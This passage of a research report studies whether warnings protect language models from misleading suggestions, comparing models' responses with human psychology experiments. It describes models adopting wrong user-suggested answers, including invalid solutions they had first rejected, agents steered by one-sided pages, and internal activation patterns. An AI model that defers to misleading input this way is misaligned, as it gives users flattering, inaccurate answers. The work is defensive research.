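Experiments on the models' internal activity suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Kawada and Kellis found a pattern of activity that distinguished valid from invalid suggestions. Artificially strengthening or weakening it changed a Gemma model's answers but had almost no effect on a Llama model's. A warning that made both models better at spotting errors might therefore protect only the Gemma model.

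### How well human experiments predict models' answers

There are good reasons to expect models to respond to warnings somewhat as people do. They learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people heeding warnings and distrusting salesmen. In short stories about advisers who stood to earn a bonus, leading models, like people, judged much as a rational listener would. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes the broadest evidence, a set of replications by Cui and colleagues. Across dozens of psychology experiments, GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions.

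A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes, such as lower trust after a warning. In an interaction, the effect of one factor depends on another. A gain in discernment is an interaction because the warning must reduce trust in false items more than in true ones. A warning that works better from one source than from another is also an interaction. The lower figure, for interactions, is therefore the better guide to most questions about warnings. It means that GPT-4 failed to reproduce about a third to a half of the published interactions.

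GPT-4 also tended to show larger effects than people did, and it sometimes showed an effect where the original study had found none. A developer who tested a useless warning on simulated participants might therefore conclude that it worked. Even the cases where GPT-4 matched the human results may overstate how well it simulates people, since its training data could have included descriptions of some of the experiments.

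Models' answers can also diverge from people's when a slight change in wording greatly alters a question's meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, even with CENTAUR, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in psychology experiments. They recommend checking models against human answers in every new application.

Similarities between people and models can also disappear from one model to the next. *CogGym* (2026), a project for comparing human and machine cognition, cites a 2023 paper by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, which found that human-like intuitive errors in reasoning emerged in earlier language models but disappeared in ChatGPT. A match between people and one model is therefore weak evidence that the next model will also resemble people.

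How models respond to even a single kind of input depends on its format. In Schuster and colleagues' study, models treated a repeated table almost as if it came from a second source, but in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic task, models largely discounted an identical message when they received it again. Changing "I believe the answer is" to "my calculator showed" also made a user's wrong answer more persuasive in all nine models. A theory of how people react to repetition or authority could match either set of results by chance.

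### Model size and reasoning

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models become more like careful human readers, so the argument from human experiments may not grow stronger with time. On word problems, more capable models adopted fewer of the answers they were shown. But Llama-3.3-70B adopted a shown answer 25,322 times, compared with 34,564 for Llama-3.1-70B, a model of the same size, so training matters as well as scale. On the logic puzzles, the newer model adopted every invalid solution it had rejected. Some of the strongest agents have done better in other tests, including the Codex agents that one-sided dossiers did not significantly steer.

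Whether a warning helps also depends on the model's ability. On arithmetic problems that models could hardly ever solve alone, suggesting a wrong answer close to the right one raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems they usually solved, the same kind of suggestion lowered it from 76.3% to 22.4%. A warning that led a model to ignore suggestions would prevent this drop, but also the gain on the harder problems. The same warning could therefore help one model and harm a weaker one, even if both responded to it in the same way.

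Reasoning helps when a model uses it to check. In held-out problems on electrical circuits and DNA sequences, Gemma-4-31B adopted wrong suggestions in 45% of the trials with the shortest working and 21% of those with the longest. The rate was 93% when it had to answer directly. The model chose how long to work, so easier problems could explain some of the difference between short and long working. Ten of the twelve models wrote almost nothing before they answered, although they had room for thousands of words, so permission to reason is evidently not enough to make a model check.

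### Testing for a shared mechanism

A better test would vary only the supposed mechanism in the warning and give people and models the same new material. Each version of the warning would need to be tested on both true and false items.

| Change to the experiment | Result if the human explanation applies | Result if something else is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the refutation with unrelated text of the same length | Protection against the refuted argument falls | Protection stays the same, so the notice or instruction was enough |
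| Have the reader write counterarguments before the misleading page, or write as much on another subject | Counterarguments protect better | Both kinds of writing have the same effect |
| Describe the tactic without telling the reader to be careful | The reader still spots the tactic in new material | The effect disappears without the instruction |
| Reword the warning without changing its meaning | People and models respond much as before | Models' responses change and people's do not |

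To test whether a warning works by prompting a check, an experimenter could give only some agents a search tool. If the warning improves discernment only in agents that can search, the check probably explains the gain. If it reduces actions on true and false pages equally in both groups, it probably acted as an instruction to be cautious.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity could measure whether a warning strengthens the pattern that marks a suggestion as invalid, then suppress that pattern and see whether the protection disappears. In a model like the Llama that Kawada and Kellis studied, a warning might strengthen the pattern without changing the answers. The model would then have detected the problem, as a warned person might, but not used that information when answering.
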